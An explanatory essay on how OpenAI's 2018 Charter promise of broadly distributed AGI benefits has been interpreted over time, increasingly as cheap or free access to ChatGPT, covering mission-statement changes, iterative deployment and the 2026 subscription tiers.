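# OpenAI's promise of broadly distributed benefits and its reading as access to ChatGPT

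## What does OpenAI's Charter promise about sharing the benefits of AGI?

OpenAI is an artificial intelligence company based in San Francisco. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded it in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its best-known product is ChatGPT, a chatbot it released in November 2022 that people can use for free or by subscription. It also sells access to its models through an API (application programming interface), which developers use to build the models into their own software, paying by the amount of text processed. The company describes its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity.

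OpenAI explained what it meant by this in the OpenAI Charter, a single page of principles published in April 2018. The Charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and grouped OpenAI's commitments under four headings: broadly distributed benefits, long-term safety, technical leadership and cooperative orientation. OpenAI was still a nonprofit with no products to sell. It released its API two years later and ChatGPT four years later. Sutskever told The Next Web that OpenAI had consulted other institutions so that the principles would feel right to people outside OpenAI too (*The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines*, 2018).

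### The two paragraphs on benefits

The Charter's promise to share AGI's benefits is two short paragraphs long. OpenAI first commits to using "any influence we obtain over AGI's deployment" so that AGI serves "the benefit of all".

"Influence" covers more than ownership of the system. Elsewhere on the same page, OpenAI says that it would count its mission as fulfilled if its work helped somebody else build beneficial AGI, and that it would stop competing with a safety-conscious project that got close first and start assisting it. So the commitment has to cover a world in which another laboratory builds AGI and OpenAI has only a contract or an advisory role. The commitment also depends on how much influence OpenAI has, so it would owe nothing under this clause if it had none and a great deal if it built the first AGI. "Deployment" is a narrower term that usually refers to the release of a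 finished system, including who may use it, on what terms and with what limits. One can argue about whether it also covers the money that the system then brings in. Setting a price for AGI is plainly a decision about deployment, but paying a dividend out of the proceeds may not be one.

The clause describes what the use of AGI must achieve but leaves open who uses it. Some AI systems could benefit everyone without everyone having access to them. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an AI tool for discovering drugs. Few people outside pharmaceutical research would gain much from using it directly, and someone could easily repurpose it to find new toxins. A small group could run it under tight restrictions while the medicines went to anyone who needed them.

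On the weakest reading, "the benefit of all" requires only that humanity as a whole comes out ahead, even if some people lose. Stricter readings require that nobody ends up worse off, that every person gains something, or that the gains are shared fairly. The word "all" fits poorly with the weakest reading, but the text doesn't settle which of the others is meant. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* that every person has a moral claim to gain materially from advanced technology, including people who contributed nothing to it. They hold that a mere opportunity to benefit doesn't satisfy this claim, and they treat a say in how the technology is governed as a separate claim. They give five arguments (from human rights, beneficence, the luck of birth, the shared stock of human knowledge and global economic justice) and concede that no single one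 is decisive. The argument from human rights, for instance, weakens once people's basic needs are met.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue about what people are owed, so their paper isn't evidence of what OpenAI's drafters intended. But it does show how demanding a universal standard can be. They note that two billion people lack internet access, and an online product, however cheap, gives those people nothing directly. They describe products that are free at the point of use as one route to universal benefit, alongside openly released models, provision by states and coordinated international action.

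OpenAI itself has not always used the standard of benefiting everyone. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) restated the mission as benefiting all of humanity, but a few lines later spoke of ensuring that breakthroughs benefit "the most people possible". A policy that helps seven billion people and harms one billion could meet this second standard if no other policy would help more people, even though it would not benefit all of humanity.

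In the second half of the sentence, OpenAI commits not to enable any use of "AI or AGI" that would harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". Because this half covers AI as well as AGI, it applied to whatever OpenAI was building in 2018 and applies to ChatGPT now. It also rules out a case that the benefit clause arguably allows, in which a ruler with sole command of AGI makes everyone richer while holding power that nobody could check.

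They do so loosely. The word "unduly" allows some concentration of power, as it must if any company is to build a leading system, and OpenAI did not say how much is too much. OpenAI's own position also may not count as a "use" of AI, since the clause could be aimed only at customers and governments that might turn a system against others. OpenAI's leaders seem to have taken a broader view of the mission. In an account of its break with Musk, published after he sued, OpenAI said it had refused his terms for a for-profit company because it was "against the mission for any individual to have absolute control" of OpenAI. As a defendant, OpenAI had good reason to describe the talks this way, and they took place before the Charter came out. Still, the explanation makes little sense if who controls OpenAI doesn't matter to the mission.

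OpenAI begins the other paragraph by stating that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary is someone, such as a trustee, who must by law put another party's interests first. OpenAI gives its reason in the next sentence, where it says it expects to need "substantial resources" and promises to minimise conflicts of interest among its staff and other stakeholders that could get in the way of broad benefit. Raising large sums creates a group of people who gain when the company gains, whether or not anyone else does, and the duty is there to protect everyone else from that group. The protection is weaker than the legal term suggests, since a company can minimise conflicts of interest and still have serious ones.

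Humanity can't sue to enforce this duty, either. *Who Will Enforce AI's Social Purpose?* (Tallarita, 2024) argues that Musk's lawsuit shows how hard it is, even for well-intentioned founders, to bind a company to an enforceable social purpose. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, quotes the Charter's fiduciary sentence beside similar declarations from Google DeepMind and Anthropic. She argues that all three companies, despite quite different legal structures, resolve tensions in favour of financial interest because the cost of training and running AI forces them to keep raising money. That is a sweeping judgement, and it concerns the companies' conduct more than their wording, but OpenAI's drafters foresaw the same pressure when they wrote about marshalling resources.

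### What the wording leaves open

Neither paragraph mentions a product, a price, a share or a vote. OpenAI didn't specify how broadly the benefits would be distributed. It gave no number of people or countries, no minimum for the poorest, and no ratio between what investors may take and what everyone else should receive. It named no outside judge to decide when AGI has arrived or when power has become unduly concentrated.

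The duty to spread benefits also applies only to AGI. For the years before AGI, OpenAI made a more modest commitment to provide "public goods that help society navigate the path to AGI". In 2018 this mainly meant publishing research, and OpenAI warned that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less. Read literally, the benefit clause doesn't require OpenAI to offer a free chatbot before AGI, and offering one is at most preparation for fulfilling the clause or a first step towards it.

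Some of this vagueness is forgivable, because nobody in those years knew what form AGI would take. In a post on its technical goals, OpenAI (2016) had listed a household robot, an agent that understands language and a single agent able to solve a wide variety of games. A charter with rules about subscription prices would have looked strange. But the vague wording means people can claim that very different arrangements, from a free app to a worldwide dividend, honour the same sentence.

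### What the founders said in 2015

OpenAI had been more definite at its founding. In its announcement of December 11, 2015, OpenAI (2015) wrote that AI should be "an extension of individual human wills" and "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". A day later, MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same passage from OpenAI's website, but with the ending "as is possible safely". The announcement on OpenAI's site today does not include the word "safely". OpenAI may have removed it later, or its website may have carried both wordings at the time.

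The founders proposed to distribute AI itself. OpenAI also promised to "build value for everyone rather than shareholders", to encourage its researchers to publish, and to share any patents with the world. Sharing patents has precedents. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh recall that Volvo let other manufacturers use the three-point seat belt royalty-free after its engineer Nils Bohlin invented it in 1959, and the design spread quickly around the world. By contrast, the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons in the seventeenth century, kept obstetric forceps secret for more than three generations.

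In an interview with the journalist Steven Levy at OpenAI's launch, Altman said that whatever OpenAI developed would be open source and available to everyone, when it might otherwise belong to a single company such as Google. Musk argued that if everyone has AI, no small group can use it to dominate the rest. Levy asked whether wide release would also spread the dangers. Altman replied that he had debated this with Musk for many hours and still wasn't certain. But he thought secrecy had a poor record as a security measure, and he asked whether Google, the American government, the Chinese government or ISIS should hold the technology if only one party could.

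The plan depended on open source. A person who has a copy of a program can run it and change it without asking anyone, so distribution in the 2015 sense would have given people some control over AI as well as the ability to use it. An account with an online service only lets a person use the AI, for as long as the provider allows.

However, openness was never a fixed commitment. Brockman wrote in January 2016 that the mission was the one immutable goal and that everything else was a tactic. By June, OpenAI was describing the mission as ensuring that "AI's benefits", and no longer AI itself, would be "as widely and evenly distributed as possible". An early version of its website, from when it had 60 staff, used the same wording for the benefits of AGI. The shift from distributing AI to distributing its benefits matters because a company can share the benefits of a technology while keeping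 the technology to itself.

The Charter then promised "broadly distributed" benefits but did not use the word "evenly". Benefits can reach many people even if some receive much more than others. OpenAI's tax filings suggest that it had not given up on equality in 2018. In *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, Gioino (2026) found "widely and evenly distributed" in every filing up to the one for 2023. The filing for 2024 omits the phrase and gives the mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity".

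### Access, income, ownership and control

"Benefit" can mean access to a technology, income from it, ownership of it or control over it. Residents of a town that buys cheap electricity from a privately owned power plant have access, but the profits go to the owner, who can also raise the price, ration the supply or close the plant. Income, ownership and control can each change separately. A tax on the plant that funded a yearly payment to every household would give residents income without ownership. Shares would make them owners, though a small holding brings little control. A public regulator with the power to set the price would give them some control over a plant they still didn't own.

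Comparing AI to electricity suits OpenAI's business. Tom's Guide's *'People will buy intelligence from us on a meter'*, which takes its title from a remark by Altman, likens AI to the grid because most people don't generate their own power, and companies that use AI through an API likewise rely on systems someone else runs.

Seger and colleagues drew a similar set of distinctions in 2023, when AI companies were talking a good deal about "democratising" AI without explaining what they meant. They found four meanings in use:

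- Democratising use means making AI easier for many people to use, through lower costs, simpler interfaces or better internet connections.
- Democratising development means helping more people to design and build it. BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages, was the product of more than 1,000 volunteers.
- Democratising profits means spreading the value that goes to the companies in charge, by philanthropy, by taxation or by a binding promise to donate part of any extraordinary windfall.
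- Democratising governance means spreading influence over decisions about AI, for example through legislation or through assemblies of citizens chosen by lot.

This scheme has no separate category for ownership, though a shareholder's claim to profits is more secure than a gift or transfer, which the giver may be free to stop. *Shared Code*, by the research organisation Collective Intelligence Project, does treat ownership as a separate question. It recommends that AI companies experiment with shared ownership and with giving stakeholders at all levels a part in decisions. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, by Clare, Manning and Dennis, divides benefit sharing into the sharing of resources, access and profits. All of these schemes distinguish access from money.

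*Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) examined how papers on language processing and machine learning use the word "democratisation". It found that the usual aim was wider access and use, especially by people without expertise. Three-quarters of the papers gave no goal for democratisation, though the exact share is somewhat uncertain because only one person did the labelling.

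Seger and colleagues put governance before access. A public with a real say might choose to restrict some AI systems, as it restricts certain medicines, and wider access would then go against the democratic decision. They suggest that anyone who only means "make available to everyone" should call it broad accessibility. OpenAI's founders instead wanted AI spread "in the spirit of liberty" to individuals who wouldn't need anybody's permission to use it. Someone who shares that view will not readily agree that a collective decision should override a person's use of a tool.

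Access and income both bear most directly on the Charter's benefit clause. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* described the cap then in place on its investors' returns as partly a way to share the benefits with society. The clause about concentrated power mainly concerns control, since a company can serve every person on Earth while making all the decisions alone. Musk's 2015 argument does connect that clause with access, but he and Altman were discussing open-source systems that people could run themselves. Altman (2026) accepts the distinction between access and control in *Our principles*, writing that "in addition to giving everyone access to AI", key decisions about it must go through democratic processes and not rest with AI laboratories alone.

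## How did OpenAI come to read the promise as access to its products?

OpenAI had no products when it published the Charter, and a year later it still didn't want to develop any. In March 2019 it set up OpenAI LP, a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control that could raise money from investors. In the announcement, OpenAI (2019) wrote that it could create the most value by "focusing exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products". It would eventually owe its investors a return, but hoped to work out how to earn it "only once we've created safe AGI".

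Under that plan, the benefits would reach the world mainly as money. OpenAI expected a successful AGI to generate "orders of magnitude more value" than it owed its investors and staff. Their returns were capped, and everything above the cap would belong to the nonprofit. OpenAI didn't explain how the nonprofit would spend the money or discuss who would get to use the AGI.

### Products as a way to pay for research

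OpenAI's plan to do without products ended after fifteen months, in June 2020, when it opened its API to approved developers and offered them models from its GPT-3 family. OpenAI (2020) explained that it still cared most about AGI benefiting everyone, and that commercial products were "one of the ways to make sure we have enough funding to succeed". It also wanted to see what went wrong when people used powerful systems outside the laboratory.

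OpenAI gave three reasons for offering the models through an API instead of releasing them as open source. The API would bring in revenue. Few organisations other than big companies could have run such large models themselves, and OpenAI hoped the API would make them available to smaller businesses. OpenAI could also cut off a customer who misused the API, but it couldn't recall a model that people had already downloaded.

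OpenAI was already citing wide access in 2020, but as a reason to choose an API over open source. Its products were meant to fund the mission. OpenAI described them differently in December 2024, when it was trying to change its corporate structure. In *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission*, OpenAI (2024) wrote that it had built its first product because it needed to show investors some revenue before AGI arrived, and that with this product it had begun delivering the "benefits" part of its mission without having to wait for AGI. The closest it had come to that claim in 2020 was a hope that developers would build beneficial things with the API.

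ChatGPT followed on November 30, 2022, and let people who didn't write code use OpenAI's models. Three months later, in a strategy statement called *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI wrote that it wanted the world to share widely and fairly in the "benefits of, access to, and governance of AGI". It called for a global conversation about how to govern AI systems, how to distribute the benefits they generate and how to share access to them. Listing benefits and access separately suggests that OpenAI did not consider them the same thing.

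Money was still prominent in early 2023. *Planning for AGI and beyond* mentions that the nonprofit's control would let OpenAI sponsor "the world's most comprehensive UBI experiment" (universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone). A few weeks later, Cade Metz profiled Altman for the New York Times in an article reprinted by the NZ Herald (2023). Metz wrote that Altman's "grand idea" was for OpenAI to capture much of the world's wealth by creating AGI and then redistribute it to the people. This is Metz's paraphrase, but it matches the 2019 plan closely enough to be believable. Altman himself tossed out figures of $100 billion, $1 trillion and $100 trillion. He wasn't sure how the company would hand the money out, but told Metz, "I feel like the AGI can help with that."

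### The turn in 2024

By the following spring, OpenAI was no longer describing the promise in terms of redistribution. Musk sued OpenAI in early 2024, accusing it of betraying its founding purpose, and OpenAI (2024) replied on March 5 under the heading "We advance our mission by building widely-available beneficial tools". It cited a free version that it said hundreds of millions of people used every day. That figure was probably too high, since nine months later OpenAI reported a little over 300 million users a week.

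The reply also gave examples of institutions using OpenAI's models. Albania was using them to speed up its accession to the European Union. Digital Green, an organisation that advises farmers in Kenya and India, had used them to cut the cost of its advice a hundredfold. A healthcare provider in Rhode Island had used them to simplify its surgical consent forms from a college reading level to that of an eleven-year-old. The people who benefit in these cases may never have opened ChatGPT. "Access" in this broad sense can help people without an account, but only if an institution that has one chooses to help them.

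OpenAI also published a January 2016 email from Sutskever to show that Musk had never expected it to open-source AGI. Sutskever wrote that the word "Open" in the company's name meant sharing "the fruits of AI" with everyone once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI's quotation left out what Sutskever wrote next, that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". The full message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of correspondence from the lawsuit and OpenAI's own posts. Sutskever was answering a blog post about a "hard takeoff", a very sudden leap in AI's abilities, and he worried that open-sourcing everything would help somebody unscrupulous with a lot of hardware build an unsafe AI first.

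Sutskever's email is good evidence that OpenAI's leaders had separated sharing AI from sharing its benefits within weeks of the launch. It is much weaker evidence that they took those benefits to mean access to AI tools, because the "fruits" he mentioned could be medicines, money or a chatbot. Brockman was no more specific two months later when he drafted answers for a Wired fact-checker, promising that OpenAI would give away "all the benefits of all of our research" even if it one day stopped giving away the research.

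Altman made the new reading explicit in May 2024, on the day OpenAI put its newest model into the free version of ChatGPT. In *GPT-4o*, a post on his personal blog, he wrote that a key part of the mission was to give people "very capable AI tools" at little or no cost. The founders' "initial conception" had been to create AI and use it to produce all sorts of benefits for the world. It now looked to him as though OpenAI would create the AI and other people would use it to make things "that we all benefit from".

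He then added, "We are a business and will find plenty of things to charge for". The money from paying customers would help OpenAI provide a free service to what he hoped would be billions of people. In 2020 OpenAI had sold products to fund its research into AGI. Now it was selling some products to fund free ones, and providing those was part of the mission.

Altman's history is slightly oversimplified, because both conceptions were there before OpenAI existed. In June 2015 he proposed to Musk a laboratory that would try to build general AI before anyone else, for the sake of "individual empowerment", and the drafts the two exchanged that December were about disseminating AI technology as broadly as possible. That is closer to the 2024 reading than to the "initial conception". But the June email also contained the other idea, that a foundation would own the technology and use it "for the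 good of the world". Where it wasn't obvious what that meant, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. The 2019 plan leaned towards central control. In 2024 Altman returned to individual empowerment, but he now meant an account on OpenAI's servers instead of the open-source software he had promised in 2015.

### From a free chatbot to a "personal AGI"

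A year later Altman used the same contrast to justify a new corporate structure. In a letter to employees published that May (OpenAI, 2025), he recalled that many people around the early OpenAI had thought AI should be in the hands of "a few trusted people", and could imagine an oracle telling scientists and presidents what to do. OpenAI now saw a way for AGI to "directly empower everyone", and he called ChatGPT one of the most direct ways he and his colleagues could imagine to fulfil the mission. Demand exceeded supply, he wrote, and offering the service to all of humanity would take hundreds of billions of dollars and perhaps eventually trillions.

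In *Our principles*, published in April 2026, Altman presented a choice between a handful of companies controlling superintelligence and people holding power "in a decentralized way". OpenAI's goal was therefore to put "truly general AI" into the hands of as many people as possible. Earlier that month he had compared AGI to Tolkien's ring of power, which "makes people do crazy things". Desmarais (2026) reports in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* that Altman concluded the only remedy was to share the technology broadly so that nobody had the ring.

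The most ambitious version came on June 8, 2026, in *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, divided the company's history into a research phase, a product phase and a third phase just beginning, in which the task was to make advanced AI abundant, affordable and easy enough for everybody to use. They set three goals: to build an automated AI researcher, to accelerate the economy and to "give everyone on Earth a personal AGI".

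Altman and Pachocki didn't define a personal AGI. If the Charter's definition still applies, it would give people far more than a chatbot does. Its value to them would depend heavily on how much computing power came with it, whether it was free, and whether OpenAI could switch it off. Altman and Pachocki wrote only that people should be able to use AI "as much as they need". They took the electrification of rural America in the 1920s as their model, and conceded that many of its benefits had reached people unevenly. OpenAI had made a similar comparison in *AI progress and recommendations*, where it said it expected access to advanced AI to become a basic utility on a par with electricity, clean water or food.

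### The mission in the tax filings

As a tax-exempt nonprofit, OpenAI has had to describe its mission every year in a return to the US tax authority, which can use the description to judge whether the organisation still deserves its exemption. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, collected the wording for each year from 2016 to 2024:

- In the filing for 2018, OpenAI dropped a sentence about building AI as part of a larger community and openly sharing its "plans and capabilities".
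- For 2020 it shortened "benefit humanity as a whole" to "benefit humanity".
- For 2021 it stopped aiming to "help the world build safe AI technology" and aimed instead to "develop and responsibly deploy" such technology itself.
- For 2022 it added that its AI would "safely" benefit humanity.
- For 2024 it replaced the whole text with the single short sentence about benefiting all of humanity.

The change most relevant to access came in the filing for 2021, the first full year in which OpenAI had a product. That filing added the word "deploy" to the mission, and OpenAI took over a job it had previously wanted to help others do. None of the filings mentions access, free tools or users, so the access reading is OpenAI's interpretation of its mission and was never part of the official statement.

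The 2024 cut has attracted the most criticism. Gioino reports that Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, thinks it will be hard to hold OpenAI's boards to account for safety without the word "safely". The same cut removed the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and the one about even distribution. OpenAI had already stated its mission in short form in its 2018 Charter and left the older text in its tax returns, so the change was less sudden than it looks. Still, outsiders now have less to measure the company against. In 2023 they could have asked whether a system of free and paid tiers distributes benefits "evenly", but the 2024 sentence no longer contains that word.

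### The argument for access

OpenAI's leaders have never set out their argument in one place, but it can be pieced together from these texts. It starts from a claim about what AGI is. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from 2025, says the company used to picture AGI as a single moment when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. The company now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, with the first AGI as "just one point" among them. If that's right, it would be arbitrary to hold back the benefits until a particular system arrives. OpenAI drew the same conclusion in December 2024, when it described the mission as "a continuous objective rather than just building any single system".

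A gradual path to AGI is a good reason to start sharing early, but it doesn't show that sharing early systems fulfills a promise about later ones. The Charter's definition of AGI sets a threshold, which is outperforming people at most paid work, and OpenAI repeated that definition in a footnote to the same December 2024 post. A system that met this threshold would raise questions about income that a homework helper doesn't, even if one developed gradually into the other.

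The next argument is that hundreds of millions of people know their own problems better than OpenAI does, so the company would do more good by giving them a general tool than by choosing the uses itself. Altman and Pachocki list possible uses, such as making sense of a medical bill, caring for an ageing parent and starting a small business. In *Our principles*, Altman also argues that users should have wide latitude because people's needs differ. This argument is the most persuasive part of the case. OpenAI's staff, for example, would probably not have thought of simplifying surgical consent forms in Rhode Island. The argument is weaker for people who lack the money, connection or skills to use the tool, and for benefits such as a new vaccine that no individual user can produce alone.

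OpenAI's leaders also believe that wide use spreads power. In his answers for Wired in 2016, Brockman suggested that many agents of roughly equal ability could "keep any one bad actor in check". In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI listed "decentralized power" among the results it expected from wide access. Altman and Pachocki wrote that "access matters" because concentrated power makes societies fragile and shared power makes them resilient.

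Brockman's argument depends on the agents having about the same capabilities. A person with a free account doesn't have the same capabilities as a company that runs the best models for its own purposes, and the first goal in *Built for broad benefit* is an automated researcher that would speed up OpenAI's own work. Wide access might still spread power among users, for instance between a tenant and a landlord's lawyer, without shifting any from OpenAI to them. OpenAI seems to recognize part of this problem. In *Introducing AI Futures*, it wrote that the balance of power would be wrong if individuals lacked "broad access and control" over their tools, and equally wrong if any malicious individual could easily harm thousands or millions of people.

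The last part of the argument is that people, companies and governments can't prepare for AGI by reading about it, so they should gain experience with each stage as it comes, while mistakes still do little harm. OpenAI calls this policy iterative deployment.

### Iterative deployment

In each cycle of iterative deployment, OpenAI releases a system, watches how people use and misuse it, and changes its safeguards and the next, stronger model in response. By 2023 OpenAI had two main reasons for working this way. It would learn from weaker systems and avoid having only "one shot to get it right" with a very powerful one, and the public would have time to adjust the economy and pass laws.

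The policy goes back to GPT-2, a language model from February 2019 that could write a few coherent paragraphs but often drifted into nonsense after that. OpenAI feared misuse, so it let some journalists try a demonstration, released a smaller version, and published the full model months later. Nolan (2025) recalls in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* that many academics thought the danger was exaggerated and some suspected a publicity stunt.

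The API let OpenAI watch and adjust much more closely. It approved customers one at a time and reviewed every application before it went live, asking who the end users were and how freely they could generate text. It could also withdraw permission later. Iterative deployment therefore suits a company that rents out its models. The company can reverse a step only while it controls the system, so the policy favours giving users access over giving them ownership or control.

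OpenAI has given more than one account of GPT-2's delayed release. In 2025 it attributed the delay to its old belief that AGI would arrive suddenly, which had led it to treat weak systems with "outsized caution". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, quoted the passage as calling the caution "disproportionate" and stating that OpenAI "didn't release the model". OpenAI's page now reads "initially didn't release", so the company seems to have corrected the wording. Miles Brundage, who worked on the release and later led OpenAI's policy research, rejected the whole account. He wrote on X that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages, sharing lessons at each one, and that none of the caution depended on expecting a sudden AGI. In *Our principles*, Altman moved closer to Brundage's view by crediting GPT-2 with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment, but he still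 called the original fear "a misplaced worry".

How this history is told affects who bears the burden of proof. Brundage thought the 2025 version implied that anyone who wants to delay a release needs "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers", and that otherwise the company should "just keep shipping". Even if GPT-2 was harmless, that doesn't show that waiting was a mistake, since nobody could be sure of it in February 2019.

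Critics have also objected that the public never agreed to take part. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI's risks, told Nolan that OpenAI was engaged in "reckless experimenting on the public". People who sign up for ChatGPT agree to its terms, but a translator who loses work to it or the target of a scam written with it hasn't agreed to anything. OpenAI answers that gradual release is how people come to form a view, because it lets them work out together what they want "while the stakes are relatively low". But this means people adapt to the technology after its release, without having been asked about it first. In *Governance of superintelligence*, OpenAI wrote that people around the world should decide democratically on the bounds and defaults for AI systems. It admitted that it didn't yet know how to design a mechanism for this, and it was releasing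 products in the meantime.

Releasing a product also puts pressure on rivals. Metz reported that Google, Meta and others were building similar technology when OpenAI chose to release ChatGPT, and that many in the field blamed OpenAI for setting off a race. Altman told him that sharing the technology gradually was safer than developing it in private. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI had already listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the harms that could make it change its plans for continuous deployment. By December 2024 it counted the "vibrant competition" around it as part of its impact, since its example could inspire others to advance the mission. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 30, 2026, says commercial competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power.

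That is a good answer to the fear of a monopoly, but not to the fear that five competing companies will each release too early because the other four might. Altman and Pachocki come closer to answering the second fear when they write that the incentives of competition are "hard to escape" and propose an international organisation that could slow the most advanced development when necessary. In effect, they admit that competing companies that deploy iteratively can't be relied on to set a safe pace.

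The policy also depends on small steps. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, pointed out to Nolan that it works best with frequent releases that differ only slightly, and he doubted that OpenAI's future systems would all be like that. The most radical critics reject the approach even with small steps. One is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* (2025), by MIRI, argues that if there is a decent chance of this happening, people should wait until they know how to avoid it. MIRI is plainly right that people can learn from a mistake only if they survive it. The disagreement is over whether earlier, weaker systems would reveal the problem in time.

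OpenAI doesn't claim that they always would. In the 2025 statement, it warned that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It also foresaw models too dangerous for general release. It might limit these to trusted users, or instead release "tools, systems, or technologies developed by the AI rather than the AI itself". The second option is the "initial conception" that Altman had set aside a year earlier. So even by OpenAI's account, access is the way to share benefits only while the systems are safe enough to release.

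OpenAI has been vague about when that stops. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* complained in 2023 that the company was merely promising to do everything right at "some indefinite point" when it decided AI was a threat. OpenAI's position has since changed. In its statement of November 30, 2026, ChatGPT's fourth anniversary (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*), the company argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It gave human empowerment as the reason both for those limits and for continuing to build.

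### Learning, money or convenience?

OpenAI's leaders say they changed their minds because they learned something. "We had no idea this was going to be the state of the world", Altman wrote in the 2025 letter. Much of this is plausible. Nobody in 2019 had seen hundreds of millions of people find uses for a chatbot, and it would have been strange for a company to keep its old plan after seeing that. OpenAI also found that safety in the real world differed from what it had expected in the laboratory. But Altman wrote most of this account after the fact, while he was defending a restructuring, and the talk of individual empowerment in 2015 shows that the idea wasn't new. OpenAI learned that people wanted the product, which doesn't establish that the product would spread AGI's benefits to everyone.

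The need for capital better explains why the products exist. OpenAI gave funding as a reason when it launched the API in 2020, and said so more bluntly in December 2024, though a less commercial motive would have made it look better. It had realised in 2017 that it would need billions of dollars a year, and in 2019 it estimated that building AGI would cost around $10 billion. Donors had given $137 million in cash. Investors would not provide the rest without some sign of revenue, so OpenAI began selling a product, and only later argued that the product was itself a benefit to humanity.

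The need for capital alone doesn't explain the free tier, since a company interested only in revenue could have sold only to businesses. But a large free audience is worth money too. OpenAI now describes a free tier "supported by advertising" as a step towards its mission, two years after Altman boasted that the free version carried no ads.

The remaining explanation is convenience. If selling ChatGPT fulfils the mission, OpenAI rarely has to choose between the mission and growth. This was useful against Musk, and it remains useful with regulators. The campaign Not For Private Gain quotes California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, promising to watch OpenAI for "ongoing adherence to its charitable mission", and OpenAI can easily answer him by pointing to a billion users. Treating AGI as a continuum is convenient for investors as well. Fortune (2024) pointed out that under OpenAI's structure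 at the time, they stood to receive none of the financial benefits of AGI itself. Such a rule needs a moment at which AGI arrives. In the same post in which it proposed to give investors ordinary shares, OpenAI announced that it no longer thought of the mission in terms of a single system. Zhao Ying (赵颖), writing for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, noticed similar timing in June 2026. *Built for broad benefit*, which warns about concentrated power, appeared just after OpenAI announced that it was moving towards a stock market listing.

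The timing suggests that OpenAI adopted the reading for these reasons, but it can't show that it did. OpenAI was already arguing for wide access a year before Musk sued, when the argument gave it no advantage in court. Most likely, OpenAI built products because it needed money, came to believe in them because people liked them, and relied on that belief more once it had a lawsuit to answer and investors to satisfy. A convenient belief can be sincere and correct, but it deserves closer checking than an inconvenient one because nobody inside the company has much reason to look for flaws in it.

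Brundage suggested what such checking might involve. The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024) reports that he wanted decisions about products, including their prices, to serve the mission, and worried that a well-funded nonprofit would give the company cover to become a "normal company". If access is how OpenAI keeps its promise, it should be able to defend its subscription prices and free-tier limits as matters of principle.

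### What the texts still promise besides access

OpenAI never reduced the promise to access alone. When it completed its restructuring in October 2025, its board chair wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) that the mission would advance "through both the business and the Foundation". The Foundation, OpenAI's nonprofit, would spend some of its wealth on curing diseases and protecting society from AI's risks. Altman and Pachocki rejected a future in which a few institutions control "most of the capability and most of the upside". *Our principles* still calls for democratic decisions "in addition to giving everyone access".

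These commitments differ in who is supposed to act. On access, Altman describes what OpenAI is already doing, such as buying enormous amounts of computing power and building data centres around the world to bring costs down. On income, he writes that "our governments may need to consider new economic models" so that everyone can take part in the value AI creates. On control, he names no democratic process and no decision that OpenAI would hand over. Altman and Pachocki are similarly careful about money, writing that everyone should have "an opportunity for a meaningful share" in the prosperity rather than the share itself.

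## How does OpenAI make its products cheap and widely available?

OpenAI offers ChatGPT in tiers. Anyone in a supported country can use the basic version for free. Paying customers get stronger models, higher limits and fuller use of agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. The models come in several sizes. In the GPT-6 family, released in September 2026, Luna is the cheapest, Sol the all-round model and Astra the strongest. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, ordinary chats have run on Luna for the two lowest plans and on Sol for the higher ones since October.

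Besides ordinary chat, ChatGPT includes Work, for longer jobs such as reports and spreadsheets, and Codex, an agent that writes software. "Dots" are personal agents that keep working between conversations.

| Plan | Monthly price | Model in ordinary chat | Limits on use | Ads | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | GPT-6 Luna | Unlimited everyday text; caps on images, files, voice and data analysis | Yes, in some countries | Some Work and Codex; no dots |
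| Go | $8 in the US at its January 2026 launch | GPT-6 Luna | As Free, with higher caps | Yes, in some countries | Some Work and Codex; no dots |
| Plus | $20 | GPT-6 Sol | Higher caps; some use of Astra | No | Work, Codex and, since December 2, dots |
| Pro | $100, $200 or $500 | GPT-6 Sol, or Astra for hard questions | Highest personal allowances; fastest Astra only at $500 | No | Work, Codex and dots |
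| Business | Per seat, Standard or Premium | GPT-6 Sol, or Astra for hard questions | Astra in chat: 15 messages a month (Standard) or 50 a week (Premium) | No | Work, Codex and dots |

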